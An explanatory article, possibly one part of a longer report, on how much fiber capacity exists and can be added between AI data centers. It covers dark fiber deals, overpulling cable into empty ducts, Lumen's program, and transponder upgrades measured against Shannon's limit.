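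All of this describes purchases and gives little indication of how many strands are left. A twentyfold increase can also start from almost nothing, and BTW Media pointed out that Zayo did not identify the markets that grew fastest.

In July 2026, Verizon announced that Google would pay it more than $1 billion for dark fiber to connect data centers. "We built that infrastructure for a different era," its chief executive, Dan Schulman, told investors, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026). This suggests that Verizon still had much unused fiber. But David Barden, an analyst at New Street Research, could not tell whether Verizon was reselling existing capacity or running a construction business. It may be doing both. The analyst Sebastian Barros, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance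 of Optical Networks* (2026), writes that Verizon will use existing fiber where it can and build the rest. Verizon had already agreed in 2025 to build new long-haul routes for Amazon, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon to build new, long-haul, high-capacity fiber pathways* (2025).

BTW Media notes that the public record of the Google deal does not give the routes, sites, number of strands or delivery dates. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to identify any two data centers that the fiber will connect, even though the deal is one of the largest dark fiber contracts ever announced.

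Reports about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, were vaguer still. In June 2026 the research firm Needham estimated that Nvidia might spend $5 billion to $10 billion on a fiber network over three years. In July, Wolfe Research reported that Nvidia was acquiring dark fiber across the United States, perhaps 100 pairs on each route. Nvidia had not publicly confirmed what the network was for, according to *英伟达被曝大规模收购美国暗光纤，潜在带宽达7.6Pb/s* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

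That report also shows where a widely repeated figure of 7.6 petabits per second came from:

100 pairs × 96 channels × 800 gigabits per second = 7.68 petabits per second

This figure is a generous estimate of the potential capacity of one route, although Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA Is Secretly Acquiring Massive Dark Fiber Capacity Across The US*, and Zhao both present it as the total for the network. The Fiber Broadband Association gives the current rate for a long-haul wavelength as 400 to 600 gigabits per second, which would lower the estimate to between 3.8 and 5.8 petabits per second. None of these figures measures how much fiber Nvidia has lit.

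### New cable on the busy routes

On August 6, 2026, Zayo announced that it was building more than 8,000 miles of long-haul fiber, with Nvidia as an early customer (Casper, 2026, *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*). Some of the "dark fiber" that analysts had described in July may therefore have been strands that Zayo had not yet laid. About 3,000 miles are on six new routes, including Denver to Chicago and Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia. The other 5,000 or so are on ten routes where Zayo already had a network, such as Dallas to Atlanta and Cleveland to New York.

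Zayo sells fiber, so it has an interest in telling customers that fiber is scarce. Its spending is better evidence of scarcity than its press releases, because a company with plenty of dark strands between Dallas and Atlanta would have little reason to lay more there.

The size of the new cables helps explain the shortage. When Zayo first described the program in April, it put the total at over 15 million fiber miles, an average of about 1,875 strands along each route. Its existing network had 19.9 million fiber miles on 148,000 route miles, an average of 134 strands. If Nvidia did want 100 pairs on each route, it was asking for 200 strands, more than Zayo's average route contained, including both lit and dark strands.

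People in the industry did not expect demand on this scale. In *Fiber-optic fallout*, a Rocky Mountain News article from the glut years, a TeleChoice executive said there were 800 fibers between Denver and Chicago. The executive thought this was about right for long-term needs, but saw a problem in the number of companies that had laid them, probably eight. If Zayo's new cable between the two cities has the average strand count for its program, it would have more than twice as many strands as those 800.

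Lumen has also opened a route from Seattle to Minneapolis, which Fierce Network calls its first major new route in decades. In 2024 Lumen reserved a tenth of Corning's worldwide fiber output for each of the next two years, according to Lightwave's *Verizon takes on $1B dark fiber data center deal with Google*. However, one expert cited in *Fiber becomes AI's next bottleneck* (Tomás, 2026) expects reliable electric power, rather than fiber, to be the main constraint on AI companies for the next three to five years.

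The objection that spare strands are running out is therefore probably right for buyers who want hundreds of strands on some busy American routes. Zayo says that long-haul capacity in the emerging AI corridors "is scarce or does not yet exist". But its program covers 8,000 route miles, about 8 percent of the Fiber Broadband Association's estimate for the country's long-haul network. The announcements contain much less information about the other 92 percent, and almost none about short links within cities or fiber in other countries.

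Smaller buyers may still find enough dark fiber where Nvidia cannot. A cable with six dark strands left is useless to a buyer who needs 200, but those strands make three pairs, which at 57.6 terabits per second per pair could carry about 173 terabits per second between two small data centers 60 kilometers apart. A government could also take over strands that a carrier would never offer for sale, including the ones the carrier keeps for repairs.

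The shortage is also likely to result in more dark fiber. Zayo says it will keep significant spare capacity on the new routes for future customers. If Nvidia took 200 strands in a 1,728-strand cable and lit them all at once, the other 1,528 would stay dark until someone else needed them.

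## Spare ducts and new cable without digging

A route's potential capacity counts only strands already in the ground, so an empty duct adds nothing to it. But the duct's owner can install a new cable within weeks, and that cable may have more strands than everything else on the route. An inspector who lists every strand between two sites therefore has an upper limit on capacity that holds only until someone installs more cable. The industry term for installing new cable in existing ducts without digging is overpull.

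### Why routes have empty ducts

Builders lay spare ducts, as they do spare strands, because the extra material costs little compared with the trench. On a long-distance route they typically bury several polyethylene pipes side by side, each about 40 millimeters across, put the first cable in one and cap the rest. In cities they often use larger ducts, around 100 millimeters across, and divide each one by sliding in three or four narrower pipes, called inner ducts. Microducts are narrower still, often 10 to 14 millimeters across. Each holds one thin cable, and several fit inside a 40-millimeter duct.

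A spare duct also lets the owner change the type of fiber on a route later, as a post on the CenturyLink blog points out, and provides a place for a replacement cable if another duct is damaged.

Crews reach the ducts through manholes and smaller covered boxes called handholes. These may be about a hundred meters apart in a city and more than a kilometer apart in open country. Crews install cable in runs from one access point to another, so the length of a route matters less than how far a cable can travel in a single run.

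### Pulling and blowing

Crews first check that the duct is clear by blowing a sponge through it, then a solid slug nearly as wide as the duct. If the slug sticks, the duct has filled with mud or been crushed by a root or an excavator. Someone then has to dig at that spot. Even rare blockages matter on a long route. If each kilometer of an old duct had a 1 percent chance of a blockage, a 60-kilometer route would have a 45 percent chance of at least one.

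The older way to install cable is to thread a rope through the duct, tie it to the cable and pull by hand or with a winch. The Fiber Optic Association's *Underground Installation* recommends polyester or polyaramid rope, because nylon stretches too much and can cut into the duct, and steel can damage both the duct and the cable.

Friction limits the length of a pull. In a straight, level duct, the tension at the front of the cable is its weight multiplied by the coefficient of friction. Suppose a cable weighs 300 grams per meter, the coefficient is 0.25, and the cable can stand 2,700 newtons, a common limit for outdoor fiber cable. It could then travel about 3.7 kilometers. Bends are much worse, because each one multiplies the tension that has already built up:

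tension after a bend = tension before it × e^(coefficient of friction × angle in radians)

A right-angle bend multiplies the tension by 1.48, and four of them multiply it by 4.8. If all four were near the winch, the longest possible pull would fall to less than 800 meters. If they were near the reel, they would make little difference because there is hardly any tension there. Crews therefore try to feed the cable in at the end with the most bends.

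Blowing avoids much of this problem. A machine at the mouth of the duct pushes the cable in while a compressor drives air past it. The moving air drags on the cable along its whole length, so no single point bears all the force. In another version, crews fit an airtight piston to the front of the cable, and air pressure behind the piston pulls the cable through. STL's *Installation of optical fiber cable by blowing jetting* (2025), a guide from a cable maker, recommends this version for fairly straight runs in larger ducts. The international standard for blowing, ITU's *L.156* (2018), covers both thin cables in microducts and large cables in ordinary ducts.

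A blown cable usually moves at about a meter per second. Nexans (2020), a French manufacturer, says experienced installers have reached 3,000 meters in one run with ordinary cable and ducts, while 500 to 600 meters is enough for most work near customers' buildings. *Qualifying cable blowing performances*, by Nexans' competitor Acome, acknowledges that the cable sometimes stops short of the far end. Bends are one cause, since no real duct is perfectly straight, and temperature is another. A cable that has been wound on a reel tends to stay curved and press against the duct wall. Corning's *AE Note 49* (2020) reports shorter distances for cold cables than for warm ones, and for metal-armored cables than for unarmored ones. Both effects get worse as cables get thicker.

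When a run is too long for one blowing machine, crews can put a second one at a manhole partway along. They can also bring the cable out at the manhole, lay it on the ground in a figure eight so that it doesn't twist, and then blow it onward.

The cable also has to fit with room to spare. The Fiber Optic Association recommends that a cable fill no more than 65 percent of the duct, but people calculate this percentage by either diameter or area. In a duct with an inner diameter of 32 millimeters, a common size, the widest cable allowed would be 21 millimeters by diameter or 26 by area. A 1,728-strand cable 25 millimeters across would meet the limit only by area. The largest cables on sale, at up to 40 millimeters, would not fit at all.

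These figures can be used to estimate roughly how long it would take to add a cable between two data centers 60 kilometers apart. At 2 kilometers per run, the job takes 30 runs. Each needs only about 35 minutes of blowing, but moving the equipment takes longer, so a crew might finish two or three runs a day and the whole route in two or three weeks. Technicians then have to splice the cable. If each reel holds 6 kilometers, there are nine joints plus a termination at each end. A 1,728-strand cable has 144 ribbons of 12 strands, so these 11 points need 1,584 ribbon splices in total. At five minutes each, they would take one machine about 130 hours. If the duct was clear and the cable and permits were already available, the new cable could be ready in four to six weeks, or sooner with more crews.

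### Filling, sharing and replacing

Filling an empty duct is the simplest kind of overpull. The old cables keep working throughout, and every new strand adds to the total.

If no duct is empty, a crew may be able to add a cable beside an old one. This is riskier, because the new cable rubs against the old one and can wrap around it or damage it while it carries traffic. It works best where the old cable is thin and the duct is wide. A 6-strand cable 10.8 millimeters across and an 864-strand cable 11.4 millimeters across would together fill only 14 percent of the area of a 42-millimeter duct.

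The remaining option is to replace the old cable with a denser one. The operator has to move the traffic elsewhere first, which may be impossible if the cable is the only link between two sites. An old cable can also be stuck after decades in the ground. The gain is smaller than the new strand count because the old strands are removed.

A single spare duct makes replacing cables much easier. The operator can install a new cable in it, move traffic over from an old cable, and then pull the old cable out, which frees its duct for the next new one. By repeating this, the operator could in principle replace every cable on the route without a long interruption.

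All three methods avoid trenching, but they may still need new permits. The Fiber Broadband Association notes that work on existing routes often requires them, even where the owner already has the right to use the land.

### How much American duct is empty

Nobody publishes a count of empty ducts. The closest substitute is an estimate that the research firm RVA made for the Fiber Broadband Association's June 2025 paper. It starts from the 95,000 miles of long-distance routes in the United States and assumes an average of 3.5 carriers on each route, with three ducts each:

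95,000 route miles × 3.5 carriers × 3 ducts = 997,500 duct miles

It then assumes that 40 percent of the ducts have cable in them, with an average of 400 strands:

997,500 duct miles × 40% × 400 strands = 159.6 million fiber miles

The figure of 159 million fiber miles for the country's long-distance network therefore comes from multiplying five round numbers, not from measurement. The other 60 percent of the ducts, almost 600,000 miles, would be empty.

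The paper also forecasts how much fiber companies will add from 2025 to 2029:

| Kind of work | Calculation | New fiber miles |
|---|---|---|
| New cable in empty ducts | 997,500 duct miles × 4% × 1,728 strands | 68.9 million |
| Denser cable in place of old | 997,500 duct miles × 3% × 1,328 extra strands | 39.7 million |
| Links to new data centers | 77,355 route miles × 3 ducts × 33% × 864 strands | 66.2 million |
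| New long-distance routes | 15,000 route miles × 1.5 carriers × 3 ducts × 33% × 1,728 strands | 38.5 million |

About 109 million of the 213 million total, or 51 percent, would come from cable in existing ducts. If this is right, someone who watched only for new trenches would miss about half of the new fiber.

The paper acknowledges that exact data for these inputs is not available. The association also benefits from a large forecast, which helps its case for easier permits, better tax treatment and access to public land. Fierce Network's *Data centers will need 92,000 miles of new fiber* repeats the estimate of new route miles, but its source is RVA's founder, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

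The 40 percent occupancy figure is probably the hardest assumption for an outsider to check. This table shows the results for other occupancy figures, with all the other assumptions unchanged. The fourth column assumes one 1,728-strand cable in every empty duct.

| Ducts occupied in 2024 | Fiber miles in 2024 | Empty duct miles | Fiber miles the empty ducts could add | Growth in fiber miles by 2029 |
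|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 million | 798,000 | 1,379 million | 3.7 times |
| 40% | 160 million | 598,500 | 1,034 million | 2.3 times |
| 60% | 239 million | 399,000 | 689 million | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 319 million | 199,500 | 345 million | 1.7 times |

Occupancy strongly affects the estimate of today's network and the growth rate that the paper emphasizes. It does not affect the 109 million figure, because the 4 and 3 percent are shares of all ducts, empty or full. There would be too few empty ducts for the forecast only if more than 96 percent were already occupied. Even at 80 percent occupancy, filling the spare ducts could more than double the country's long-distance fiber.

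The 109 million figure depends instead on the number of ducts and the two small percentages. With two ducts per carrier rather than three, it falls to 72 million. Each extra percentage point of ducts that carriers fill adds about 17 million fiber miles. The paper gives no source for either percentage.

The average of 400 strands per occupied duct also looks high. Together with the other assumptions, it implies that a typical carrier has 480 strands per route mile. Zayo averaged 134 before its new building program, although that figure includes city routes. If the true average per occupied duct were 250, today's network would have about 100 million fiber miles.

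The paper expects carriers to fill about 40,000 miles of empty duct by 2029. It also assumes that builders will lay three ducts on each new route and use only one, which would create about 200,000 miles of new empty duct. Under these assumptions, the national stock of empty duct would grow by more than a quarter during the largest fiber boom in 25 years, a result that does not appear in the paper.

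A national average can't show whether a particular route has a spare duct. One carrier may have ten empty ducts on a route while a neighboring carrier has none, and a duct mapped as empty may be crushed somewhere along its length.

### Lumen's old ducts

The best-documented overpull program belongs to Lumen, a large American carrier. Its ducts come from Level 3, Qwest, Broadwing and WilTel, which built networks during the boom of the late 1990s and are now part of Lumen. Level 3 laid as many as a dozen ducts on some routes, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025).

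Lumen began filling spare ducts in about 2017. By the end of 2022 it had installed around 6 million fiber miles along 24,000 route miles, according to its chief technology officer, Andrew Dugan, in Fierce Network's *Lumen beefs up long-haul network with 6M miles of fresh fiber*. That is an average of 250 strands, compared with 96 in the older cables. Dugan described the work as replacing old fiber, but on a route with several ducts Lumen could have put the new cable in an empty duct and left the old one in place.

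That December, Lumen announced that it would add another 6 million fiber miles by 2026, according to Lightwave's *Lumen to add 6 million fiber miles on intercity network* (2022). The plan covered most of the country but left out Montana, North Dakota, South Dakota and West Virginia. Dugan said the coverage depended on where Lumen had ducts to use.

Then AI companies began placing much larger orders. In August 2024 Lumen agreed to buy a new, denser cable from Corning, whose chief executive said the cable would fit two to four times as much fiber into Lumen's ducts, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Lumen Corning Strike Fiber Supply Deal*. Lumen's chief financial officer, Chris Stansbury, confirmed that range in March 2026. Until shortly before then, Lumen had put at most a little over 400 strands through a duct, but it was now installing cables with over 800 and over 1,600 "through the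 same pipes", according to FactSet's *Raymond James & Associates Institutional Investors Conference* (2026).

An overpull can raise the amount of data each strand can carry as well as the number of strands, because newer fiber loses less light. Lumen (2025) gives the loss of the new strands as 0.17 decibels per kilometer, against 0.22 for fiber made around 2000. Over 80 kilometers, two and a half times as much light gets through. On a long route with amplifiers that far apart, Shannon's formula implies room for about 1.3 more bits per symbol in each polarization.

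Lumen had overpulled 1,200 miles on 16 routes by its second-quarter 2025 results, and more than 3,200 miles on 27 routes by the end of September. The later figure was about 130 percent of its full-year target, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Lumen Technologies, Inc. FQ3 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2025). As of September 1, Lumen had added 2.2 million fiber miles over about 2,500 route miles that year. That averages 880 strands per route mile, so most of the new cable probably had 864 strands.

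Lumen reached its goal of 17 million intercity fiber miles at the end of 2025. It is targeting 47 million by the end of 2028 and about 58 million by 2031 (Lumen, 2026). The company added the last 11 million miles to its target after signing $2.5 billion of new contracts in one quarter, according to Lightwave's *Lumen further cements its AI networking presence*.

The 2028 target is ambitious. Adding 30 million fiber miles in three years would take almost 12,000 miles of 864-strand cable a year, or half as much 1,728-strand cable. In the first nine months of 2025, Lumen overpulled cable at a rate of about 4,300 miles a year. To meet the target, it would have to work nearly three times as fast with 864-strand cable, or about a third faster with 1,728-strand cable.

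The target may also include fiber within cities. Lumen's 2025 announcement called all 47 million miles "intercity", but IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen* (2025) describes them as intercity and metro miles together, and Lumen's 2026 announcement uses "intercity" only for the 17 million already installed. Not all of the new fiber will go into inherited ducts, because Lumen has bought long-term rights to ducts on 55 more routes and is building some routes from scratch.

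Lumen's plans offer a rough test of the Fiber Broadband Association's forecast, which expects 109 million fiber miles from existing ducts by 2029. In 2025 Lumen planned to add 34 million fiber miles by the end of 2028. If most of those go into existing ducts, Lumen alone would supply nearly a third of the forecast total. Adding all 15 million fiber miles in Zayo's program, including its new routes, would bring the share to 45 percent. For the forecast to hold, other carriers, such as AT&T and Verizon, would have to install more than Lumen and Zayo combined.

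### What the ducts are worth

Technology companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, are paying for most of this work through contracts that Lumen calls Private Connectivity Fabric. The contracts totaled more than $13.5 billion by November 2026, according to Narcisi (2026), in *Lumen CEO*. They cover more than cable in old ducts, so only part of that total pays for overpulling.

Lumen would rather reuse old ducts than dig new trenches. Its executives told investors that overpulls are "higher margin and lower risk", while new routes are expensive and less profitable (*Earnings call transcript*, 2025). In August 2026 Stansbury described the contracts as a way to earn money from "underutilized assets" (*Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By then Lumen was building NorthLine, a new route from Seattle to Minneapolis that will add about 2,000 route miles to its network (Fierce Network,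 *Lumen's message to Wall Street*). The most direct path between those cities crosses Montana and North Dakota, two of the states that Lumen had skipped in 2022 for lack of ducts.

A national network takes years to finish even when the ducts are already in place. Stansbury said in March 2026 that Lumen's builds still took three to four years and that deliveries had only just begun. Lumen has to install thousands of miles of cable for several customers at once, and in September 2025 it was building at 176 amplifier sites. A 60-kilometer link between two data centers needs one clear duct and no amplifier huts, so Lumen's schedule is a poor guide to how long a short overpull would take.

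Most of the new strands may also stay dark for some time. Lumen said it added 5.9 petabits per second of "total capacity" to its network in the first eight months of 2025. A single 864-strand cable on a short route could carry over four times as much, or 24.9 petabits per second at 57.6 terabits per second per pair. Long routes would carry less per pair, but Lumen had installed such cables on many routes, so the 5.9 petabits per second is almost certainly equipped or lit capacity.

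Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement gives the number of ducts still empty. On a route where Level 3 laid twelve ducts and Lumen has filled three, the other nine could hold 15,552 strands, at 1,728 per duct.

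## Raising throughput by replacing the equipment at the ends

An owner with no dark strands or empty ducts can still raise a link's capacity by replacing the equipment at its two ends. On one old undersea cable, this has multiplied the capacity of each fiber pair by more than 500. On a link with recent equipment, the gain is roughly 15 to 50 percent, because modern transponders come fairly close to a mathematical limit on how much data a noisy signal can carry.

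### Three ways to send more through one strand

The easiest way to raise throughput is to switch on more channels, each using its own wavelength of light. Engineers call this sharing of a strand wavelength-division multiplexing. Most long-distance equipment uses the C band, a range of infrared light from 1,530 to 1,565 nanometers. Current equipment extends this range slightly, to a width of 4,800 gigahertz in frequency, which has room for 96 channels spaced 50 gigahertz apart. An operator who has lit only 8 of them can add the other 88 by plugging in more transponders, without interrupting the first 8.

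Operators can sometimes raise capacity without installing new equipment. Infinera, an equipment maker now part of Nokia, developed a feature called Instant Bandwidth that lets an operator install the hardware once and pay later to activate more of its capacity. Bell Labs' *ICE6 800Gb/s high performance coherent optics* describes the feature as a way to increase, move and retire capacity quickly.

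The second way is to use a wider range of the spectrum. The L band, from 1,565 to 1,625 nanometers, lies next to the C band and adds about 4.8 terahertz. Fiber loses little light in either band, but each band needs its own amplifiers. On a short link, the operator adds an L-band amplifier in each building, along with filters that combine and separate the two bands. On a long route, every hut needs an L-band amplifier too, so the work extends beyond the ends and is easier to notice. Light in the C band also loses some power to the L band as they travel together, so engineers have to rebalance the channels.

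The third way is to send more bits per second through each hertz of spectrum. Equipment from around 2000 used on-off keying, in which a bright pulse means 1 and a dim one means 0. The receiver measured only brightness, so each symbol carried one bit. A 10-gigabit-per-second channel had a 50-gigahertz slot, which works out to 0.2 bits per second per hertz.

In coherent detection, the receiver contains its own laser, tuned to almost the same frequency as the incoming light. It mixes the two to measure the signal's phase and strength separately for each polarization. The transmitter can therefore send more data by putting a different stream on each polarization and using several phases and strengths instead of just bright and dim. A digital processor then reverses the distortion that the light picked up in the glass. According to *Case study*, an article by the undersea cable equipment maker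 Xtera, this processing completely compensates for the two main kinds of distortion.

The number of possible states sets how many bits each symbol carries. Four states give two bits, 16 give four, 64 give six and 256 give eight, and using both polarizations doubles the number of bits. Denser modulation uses more states, which are closer together and easier to confuse, so it needs a cleaner signal.

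Sending symbols faster raises the data rate of each channel but leaves room for fewer channels, because each one takes up more spectrum. A signal with 100 billion symbols per second needs at least 100 gigahertz of spectrum, and one with 200 billion needs at least 200.

### Shannon's limit

However well engineers design a transponder, noise limits the data rate it can reach without errors. For light in two polarizations, Shannon's formula for the limit is:

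C = 2B log₂(1 + SNR)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the spectrum in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each of the two polarizations carries its own signal.

Suppose a pair uses the 4.8 terahertz of the C band and has an SNR of 15 decibels, a plausible figure for a route of about 1,000 kilometers. Fifteen decibels is a ratio of 31.6, so the limit is:

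2 × 4.8 terahertz × log₂(32.6) = 48.3 terabits per second

Changing the spectrum and the SNR has very different effects:

| Spectrum | SNR | Limit (terabits per second) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 terahertz (C band) | 15 decibels | 48 | |
| 9.6 terahertz (C and L bands) | 15 decibels | 97 | +100% |
| 4.8 terahertz (C band) | 18 decibels | 58 | +19% |
| 9.6 terahertz (C and L bands) | 12 decibels | 78 | +62% |

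Adding the L band doubles the limit, because capacity is proportional to the width of the spectrum. Improving the signal-to-noise ratio from 15 to 18 decibels raises the limit by only 19 percent, even though it requires halving the noise, which is roughly the effect of halving the route's length while keeping the same distance between amplifiers. In the last row, the operator has to divide the same total amount of light between the two bands. Each band then has half as much signal, but together they can still carry 62 percent more than the C band alone.

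Stronger lasers would also improve the SNR, but only up to a certain power. Intense light slightly changes how the glass bends light, so channels distort themselves and one another. Above that power, the distortion grows faster than the signal, and capacity falls.

Xtera found that going from 4 states to 16, which doubles the data rate, takes at least 7 decibels more signal relative to noise, and that going from 4 to 8 takes about 4. These figures are close to the 7.0 and 3.7 decibels given by Shannon's formula. An operator with only 3 decibels to spare would have to stay with 4 states, although newer transponders offer intermediate settings that can use some of the margin.

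At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, Shannon's limit is about 10 bits per second per hertz. An on-off system at 0.2 reaches 2 percent of this, so better equipment could in theory multiply its capacity by 50. A system already at 8 could gain at most 26 percent, and less in practice, because real transponders always fall somewhat short of the limit. In Xtera's article, Tony Frisch likewise concludes that the gain from an upgrade depends on the starting point, and he expects smaller gains as operators begin to replace more recent systems.

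### One pair through five generations

The table shows one fiber pair with five generations of equipment, assuming a fairly short route and a full set of channels. The first three rows use typical channel widths. The C-band total for 800-gigabit channels comes from Bell Labs, and the channel count for 1.6 terabits per second comes from Helen Xenos of the equipment maker Ciena. The last column is double the one before it.

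| Rate per channel | Spectrum per channel | Channels in the C band | C-band capacity (terabits per second) | With the L band added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 50 gigahertz | 96 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| 100 gigabits per second | 50 gigahertz | 96 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 400 gigabits per second | 75 gigahertz | 64 | 25.6 | 51.2 |
| 800 gigabits per second | 91 gigahertz | 53 | 42.4 | 84.8 |
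| 1.6 terabits per second | 200 gigahertz | 24 | 38.4 | 76.8 |

The first upgrade, to coherent transponders, brought by far the largest gain. They sent four bits per symbol and about three times as many symbols per second as the old ones, and their channels still fit in the same 50-gigahertz slots. The capacity of each channel, and so of the fiber pair, rose tenfold. The next upgrade made each channel four times as fast but also wider, so fewer fit, and the pair's capacity rose by a factor of 2.7.

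The last step doubles the rate per channel, but the total for the fiber pair falls by 9 percent. This is partly because the figures come from two manufacturers, and the 800-gigabit figure is a best case. Channels of 1.6 terabits per second can also be spaced less than 200 gigahertz apart. Ciena's equipment exceeded 9 bits per second per hertz on a working cable between Norway and Britain, according to Converge Digest. At 9 bits per second per hertz, 27 of these channels would fit in the C band and carry a total of 43.2 terabits per second, 2 percent more than the 800-gigabit total.

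A higher rate per wavelength is a poor measure of how much more a fiber pair can carry. Ciena's product page, *WaveLogic 6 Extreme*, lists twice the capacity per wavelength for its 1.6-terabit equipment, but only a 15 percent increase in spectral efficiency, the number of bits per second per hertz. An owner whose spectrum is already full can therefore carry only 15 percent more. Faster channels appeal to operators mainly because they need fewer transponders. Ciena says the equipment halves the space and power needed per bit.

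News reports usually give the increase in speed per wavelength, which can be much larger than the increase in a fiber pair's total capacity. AT&T sent 1.6 terabits per second on one wavelength over 296 kilometers of its existing fiber, which Converge Digest's *AT&T Tests 1.6Tbps Wavelength Over 296km* calls a fourfold increase over the current standard of 400 gigabits. That is correct for a single wavelength, but if AT&T filled the C band with 1.6-terabit wavelengths instead of 400-gigabit ones, the pair's capacity would rise by 50 percent, from 25.6 to 38.4 terabits per second.

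Long routes carry less than the table suggests because every amplifier adds noise. Bell Labs says an 800-gigabit-generation transponder can send data at its full rate for a little over 1,000 kilometers, at 600 gigabits per second for more than 3,000 and at 400 for more than 7,500. Newer designs can carry more over long distances. Zayo and Infinera tested a 1-terabit channel, 150 gigahertz wide, on a working 1,391-kilometer route between Sacramento and Salt Lake City. According to TelecomDrive's *Zayo, Infinera Test 1 Tb/s Transmission on Live North American Network*, such channels would let that route carry 32 terabits per second in the C band and 64 with the L band added.

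### Making the change

An operator can often replace the transponders without shutting the link down. Xenos says Ciena's newest transponders fit into empty slots in equipment that customers already own, and can share a strand with older wavelengths. Technicians install a few new transponders, turn them on in an unused part of the spectrum, move some traffic across and switch off the old channels, which frees spectrum for the next few transponders. If the spectrum is full, they have to clear part of it first, perhaps by moving traffic to another fiber pair for a few hours.

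The multiplexer may need replacing too. Many older ones have fixed slots 50 or 100 gigahertz wide, which are too narrow for a channel that needs 200. Newer ones have adjustable slots.

Xenos writes that an operator can now fill both the C and L bands using a third of a single equipment rack. Bell Labs says the previous generation uses less than 0.2 watts per gigabit per second, so a fiber pair running at 57.6 terabits per second would need at most about 11.5 kilowatts at each end.

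### Two AI data centers on one pair

The figure of 57.6 terabits per second comes from a link between two AI data centers 300 kilometers apart. Internet2, a nonprofit that runs a network for American universities and research institutions, built it with an unnamed industry partner. Deaton (2025), in *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research*, reports that the link runs over a single fiber pair and uses "the full available spectrum".

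Deaton doesn't specify the bands, but the link almost certainly uses both C and L. Fitting 57.6 terabits per second into the C band alone would take 12 bits per second per hertz, well beyond any of the commercial equipment above, while using both bands takes only 6. If the link does use both, it probably has some room left, since the same pair could carry 76.8 terabits per second, a third more, at the 8 bits per second per hertz of Ciena's newest channels.

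Internet2's own backbone, finished a few years earlier, supports up to 32 terabits per second on each segment, according to Lightwave's *Internet2 cuts over automated Next Generation Infrastructure fiber network*. The new link carries 1.8 times as much, and its wider spectrum could account for the entire increase.

The 300-kilometer link was the first phase of a larger network. Deaton described plans to connect three more data centers and add 80.8 terabits per second, for a total of 138 terabits per second over more than 3,400 kilometers. These totals are sums across separate links, so no single link would carry 138 terabits per second.

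A company called WhiteFiber has announced a higher figure, 111.2 terabits per second over 83 kilometers of dark fiber joining two clusters of Nvidia H200 AI chips. It used only part of the spectrum, according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. The article compares this favorably with "full-spectrum field trials" that reached about half as much, but does not give the number of fiber pairs. To carry 111.2 terabits per second in each direction, one pair would need 11.6 bits per second per hertz, even with all of the C and L bands. WhiteFiber therefore either used more than one pair or added the two directions together. In the second case, the link carried 55.6 terabits per second each way, slightly less than Internet2's.

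### What new shore equipment did for undersea cables

Undersea cables are a good test of how much new equipment at the ends can achieve, because almost all upgrades have changed only the equipment on shore. The amplifiers lie on the seabed, and to replace them all, a ship would usually have to lift the cable and lay it again.

| Cable | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas 1 North–Columbus 2B | 2.5 gigabits per second per pair | 1.3 terabits per second per pair | 520 times |
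| Europe India Gateway | 3.84 terabits per second in total | 28.1 terabits per second in total | 7.3 times |
| A trans-Pacific cable | 0.96 terabits per second per pair | up to 4 terabits per second per pair | 4.2 times |

The first cable, Americas 1 North–Columbus 2B, entered service in 1994 with a single wavelength on each pair. Xtera began upgrading it in 2009 and finished the eighth upgrade in 2023 (Rullo, 2023, *Xtera upgrades Americas 1 North*). The upgrades added wavelengths and made each one faster, first 20 gigabits per second and later 100 or more. The resulting 1.3 terabits per second is only about a fortieth of what Internet2 gets from a pair. The cable's amplifiers were among the first of their kind, and new equipment on shore cannot widen the band they amplify or remove the noise they add.

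Europe India Gateway, a 15,000-kilometer cable, opened in 2011 with a design capacity of 3.84 terabits per second. In 2020 its owners chose Ciena to add another 24.3 terabits per second. The trade magazine Capacity (2020) reported that the new equipment was 52 percent more spectrally efficient than "previous technology". The upgrade therefore looks like a sevenfold gain over the original design but a 52 percent gain over more recent equipment.

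The owners of the trans-Pacific cable, which runs 9,600 kilometers from Japan to California, ordered coherent equipment in 2013. Converge Digest's *Alcatel-Lucent Selected for Trans-Pacific Cable Upgrade* (2013) gives 4 terabits per second as the "ultimate" capacity, with every channel in use, so the owners may not have lit all of it.

The owner of the Australia-Japan Cable installed Infinera equipment in 2014 and replaced it with a newer generation a few years later, without interrupting service. The replacement tripled the lit capacity but raised the ultimate capacity, the most the cable could ever carry, by only 60 percent, according to The Fast Mode. Better technology therefore accounts for a factor of 1.6 in the growth of lit capacity, and lighting a larger share of the ultimate capacity accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9.

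These upgrades need little or no new construction on land. Converge Digest reports that a recent upgrade to FASTER, a 9,000-kilometer cable between Japan and the United States, allowed 1 terabit per second on a single wavelength without using more space or power at the existing shore facilities.

### How much recent links can still gain

Companies connecting AI data centers today mostly start with much better equipment than the owners of a 1994 cable had. In July 2026 Brodie Gage, Ciena's chief product and technology officer, estimated that 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit optics can increase the capacity of existing infrastructure by 30 to 50 percent. Traffic on some AI routes is growing 10 to 100 times or more, and Gage said the new optics "do not come close" to meeting that demand, according to Tomás in *AI drives new demands on optical networks, Ciena says*.

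The upper end of that range matches the table of generations, where going from 400-gigabit to 1.6-terabit channels adds 50 percent. Ciena sells those optics, so it has little reason to understate what they can do, but it would also profit from new fiber, for which it sells amplifiers and other equipment.

If new equipment at the ends raises the throughput of each fiber pair by a factor of 1.5, a tenfold increase in traffic still requires about seven times as many pairs, and a hundredfold increase requires about 67 times as many. Gage said that the largest operators are already building routes with up to hundreds of pairs. The research firm Dell'Oro also thinks that better optics reduce the need for new fiber but don't eliminate it (Tomás, 2026, *Optical advances won't eliminate need for new fiber, says Dell'Oro*).

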